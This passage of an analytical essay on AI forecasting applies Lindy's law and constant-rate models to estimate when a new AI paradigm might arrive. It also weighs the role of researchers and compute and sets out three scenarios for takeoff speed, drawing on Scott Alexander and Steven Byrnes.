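It is also uncertain how long the search for a new paradigm would take. In May 2026, the writer Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect AGI to be far away. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

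Let t be the number of years since the last advance of the required size. Suppose that today is equally likely to be any point in the interval between that advance and the next one. The chance of waiting more than another s years is then

P(wait > s) = t/(t + s)

The chance is one-half when s equals t, so the median wait is t. It is three-quarters when s is t/3, so there is a 25 per cent chance that the advance comes within t/3 years. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gave the next such advance a median wait of nine years and a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of arrival within about five. He noted that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

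The same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, and a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander mentions the possibility of a long wait but bases his conclusion on the early dates, although anyone who accepts the formula has to accept both.

The answer also depends heavily on which past event we start from. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and five of them have clear dates:

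| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

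Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with LLMs. That choice is fair to the sceptics, but the transformer was largely a recombination of existing techniques, so someone who thinks AGI needs a radically new one should start from deep learning or something earlier. The list also includes only advances that led to LLMs, and another advance as large as those may not supply the ability that LLMs lack. The wait will be longer if AGI needs two new ideas or if only some large advances are relevant.

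Hindsight also affects the dates, in a way that supports Alexander's argument. Researchers did not recognise the transformer's full importance until about 2020. The next paradigm may likewise already be in a paper that few people have read.

Assuming a constant 8 per cent chance each year gives almost the same near-term odds as Lindy's law. The needed advance would have a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about three and a half years, and the median wait would be just over eight. The two formulas differ much more on long waits. The constant rate gives a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 28 years, while Lindy's law gives the same chance of waiting more than 81. So Alexander's modest claim, that a new paradigm could plausibly arrive within a few years, depends less on the choice of formula than any precise date does.

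### Would more researchers and existing chips speed things up?

Alexander considers the objection that the easiest paradigms have already been found. He replies that fields attract more researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. He thinks AI's own contributions will speed up progress further. Economic research partly supports him, as Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to sustain steady growth. Adding researchers can therefore offset the rising difficulty of making advances, but only while their number keeps increasing.

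The newcomers also have to work on finding a new paradigm. If the next paradigm takes ten times as much searching as the last one, and the field is ten times larger, the search takes as long as it did last time, provided everyone searches. If 90 per cent of the newcomers work on improving LLMs instead, the number of searchers nearly doubles, and the search takes about five times as long. Alexander writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale, which weakens his argument from the size of the field.

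He expects companies to change course quickly if scaling stops working. He suggests that after a few months of confusion, they would try existing proposals and progress would resume where it had left off. That could happen if one of the proposals were nearly ready, but an idea that had received little money or attention for years might take a long time to develop before it could compete with LLMs. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that some discoveries require a radical departure from established knowledge, that LLMs are bad at making one, and that scaling won't fix this. Another replied that people are bad at it too, so the weakness alone doesn't settle whether the current paradigm is sufficient.

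Alexander's point about chips is stronger. He says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. They now have enormous data centres, so a company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain.

But between 2017 and 2022, researchers didn't just need more money and chips. They also had to discover that predicting text at a large scale was worth doing, and then how to turn the result into a helpful assistant. Alexander's own list counts the training behind chatbots as a separate landmark. A new method might also run badly on chips designed for transformers, or need data that nobody has collected. Existing compute would probably shorten the scale-up, but it can't replace these other steps.

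If existing compute allowed a very quick scale-up, progress might not resume at the old rate that Alexander expects. A method that used the same chips much better than LLMs do could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once a company gave it enough chips.

### Byrnes and the sudden arrival of brain-like AI

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts such a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a sharp takeoff, concentrated in one place, in which a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI suddenly emerges. He doubts that LLMs will scale to superintelligence and expects the new kind of AI to learn more like a brain.

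Byrnes argues that because an LLM learns from human writing, even an early version can do something useful by imitating people, and it improves through many visible stages. A brain-like system that did not learn by imitation might be useless until its learning algorithm worked properly, and then learn almost anything. He therefore thinks that most of the work would go into making such a system relevant at all, and that getting from there to superintelligence would take only slightly more. Observers would have little warning, because the system would seem to be failing during the years of progress before it became useful.

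An obvious objection is that a much more powerful paradigm would be worth a fortune, so if one existed, someone would already have found it. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Byrnes offers a few examples of useful ideas that people could have had much earlier, including an unusually shaped baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These show that a good idea can go unnoticed, but a better bat is a much smaller advance than a new form of intelligence.

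In *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic who expects a slower takeoff argues that nearly every paradigm lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. The critic suggests that developers could modify a brain-like algorithm and train it on huge amounts of the best human data, or combine it with LLMs, which would make early versions useful and the transition smoother. The critic also argues that a simple idea can take years to develop. The core of a modern LLM might fit into a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to reach today's models.

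The history of neural networks gives the gradual view some support. Banks were using them to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, long before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest and they became the standard method in computer vision. Companies would also have strong commercial reasons to combine any promising new method with the LLMs they already sell. Byrnes's scenario is most plausible if the new method cannot be combined with LLMs and has no profitable early use.

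A delay could make the jump larger. Kokotajlo thinks takeoff might be extremely fast if it comes late, because far more compute will be available and the first successful methods will probably use it inefficiently, leaving room for easy improvements. If compute per dollar and spending on hardware kept growing at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, companies would have nearly 150,000 times as much compute after nine years. Spending can hardly grow that fast for so long, but even if budgets stayed flat, cheaper chips would provide about 38 times as much.

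### Three ways the search could go

Even if current methods cannot reach superintelligence, it matters a great deal who finds the next one and when. The dates below are rough judgements based on the forecasts above:

| Path | When a takeoff comes | How fast it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the new method | Around 2030, if automation arrives on the faster forecasts | Probably fast, with short pauses between bursts |
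| People find it with AI's help | Most likely in the 2030s, but very uncertain | Fast if the method suits existing chips, slower if it needs years of development |
| Nobody finds it for decades | After 2050, if at all | A limited burst first, then a long plateau |

If AI finds the new paradigm itself, the limits of LLMs will matter only briefly. Some investors are funding attempts to make this happen. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the start-up Discovery Loop, with backing and computing power from Google, plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures. Systems that could invent one paradigm might well invent another when the first stopped producing gains, which would keep the pauses between bursts of progress short.

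Even after a new method is found, the first system that uses it has to be trained before it can help find the next. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each feedback cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. A method that learned from far fewer examples could greatly shorten training, so the choice of paradigm would affect how long each cycle takes as well as how much progress it brings. Months of large-scale testing would still make takeoff slower than the simplest equations suggest.

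If people have to find the new paradigm, the date of takeoff depends on how much of their work AI can do. Suppose the search would take nine years without further help from AI, and 60 per cent of it is coding, experiments and analysis. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the search takes just over four years. If AI makes it instantaneous, the search still takes 3.6 years, because people do the remaining 40 per cent at their usual speed. A company could try to shorten the remaining part by paying more people to look for new paradigms, but it would have to give up some work on products that already make money.

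The takeoff could then be faster than it would have been without the delay. When deep learning arrived, a small community spent many years writing the software and building the data sets. The inventors of the next paradigm could have a very large number of automated engineers to do this work. The September paper estimates that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI reached that level and cost about as much to run as today's best models. Agents that could only recombine existing ideas would not match top researchers in every way, but refining a new method after its discovery is the kind of work they do best. How sudden the takeoff felt would depend on whether early versions of the method were useful, which Byrnes and his critics dispute.

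Lindy's law implies a substantial chance that no new paradigm is found for decades. The chance that the next comparable advance comes after 2053 is 25 per cent if we count from the transformer and almost 40 per cent if we count from deep learning. A constant rate of 8 per cent a year puts that chance at only about 10 per cent. Without a new paradigm, AI would probably still improve rapidly for some years through tuning, recombination and larger data centres. It might automate most programming and change many other jobs, and then level off.

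A long plateau would also affect how fast takeoff was once somebody found the missing idea. If companies had kept building data centres to serve ordinary customers, an enormous supply of compute would already be available for the new method, and takeoff could be very abrupt. If disappointing progress had led investors to stop paying for new chips and researchers to leave, the field would have to attract both groups again, and takeoff would be slower.
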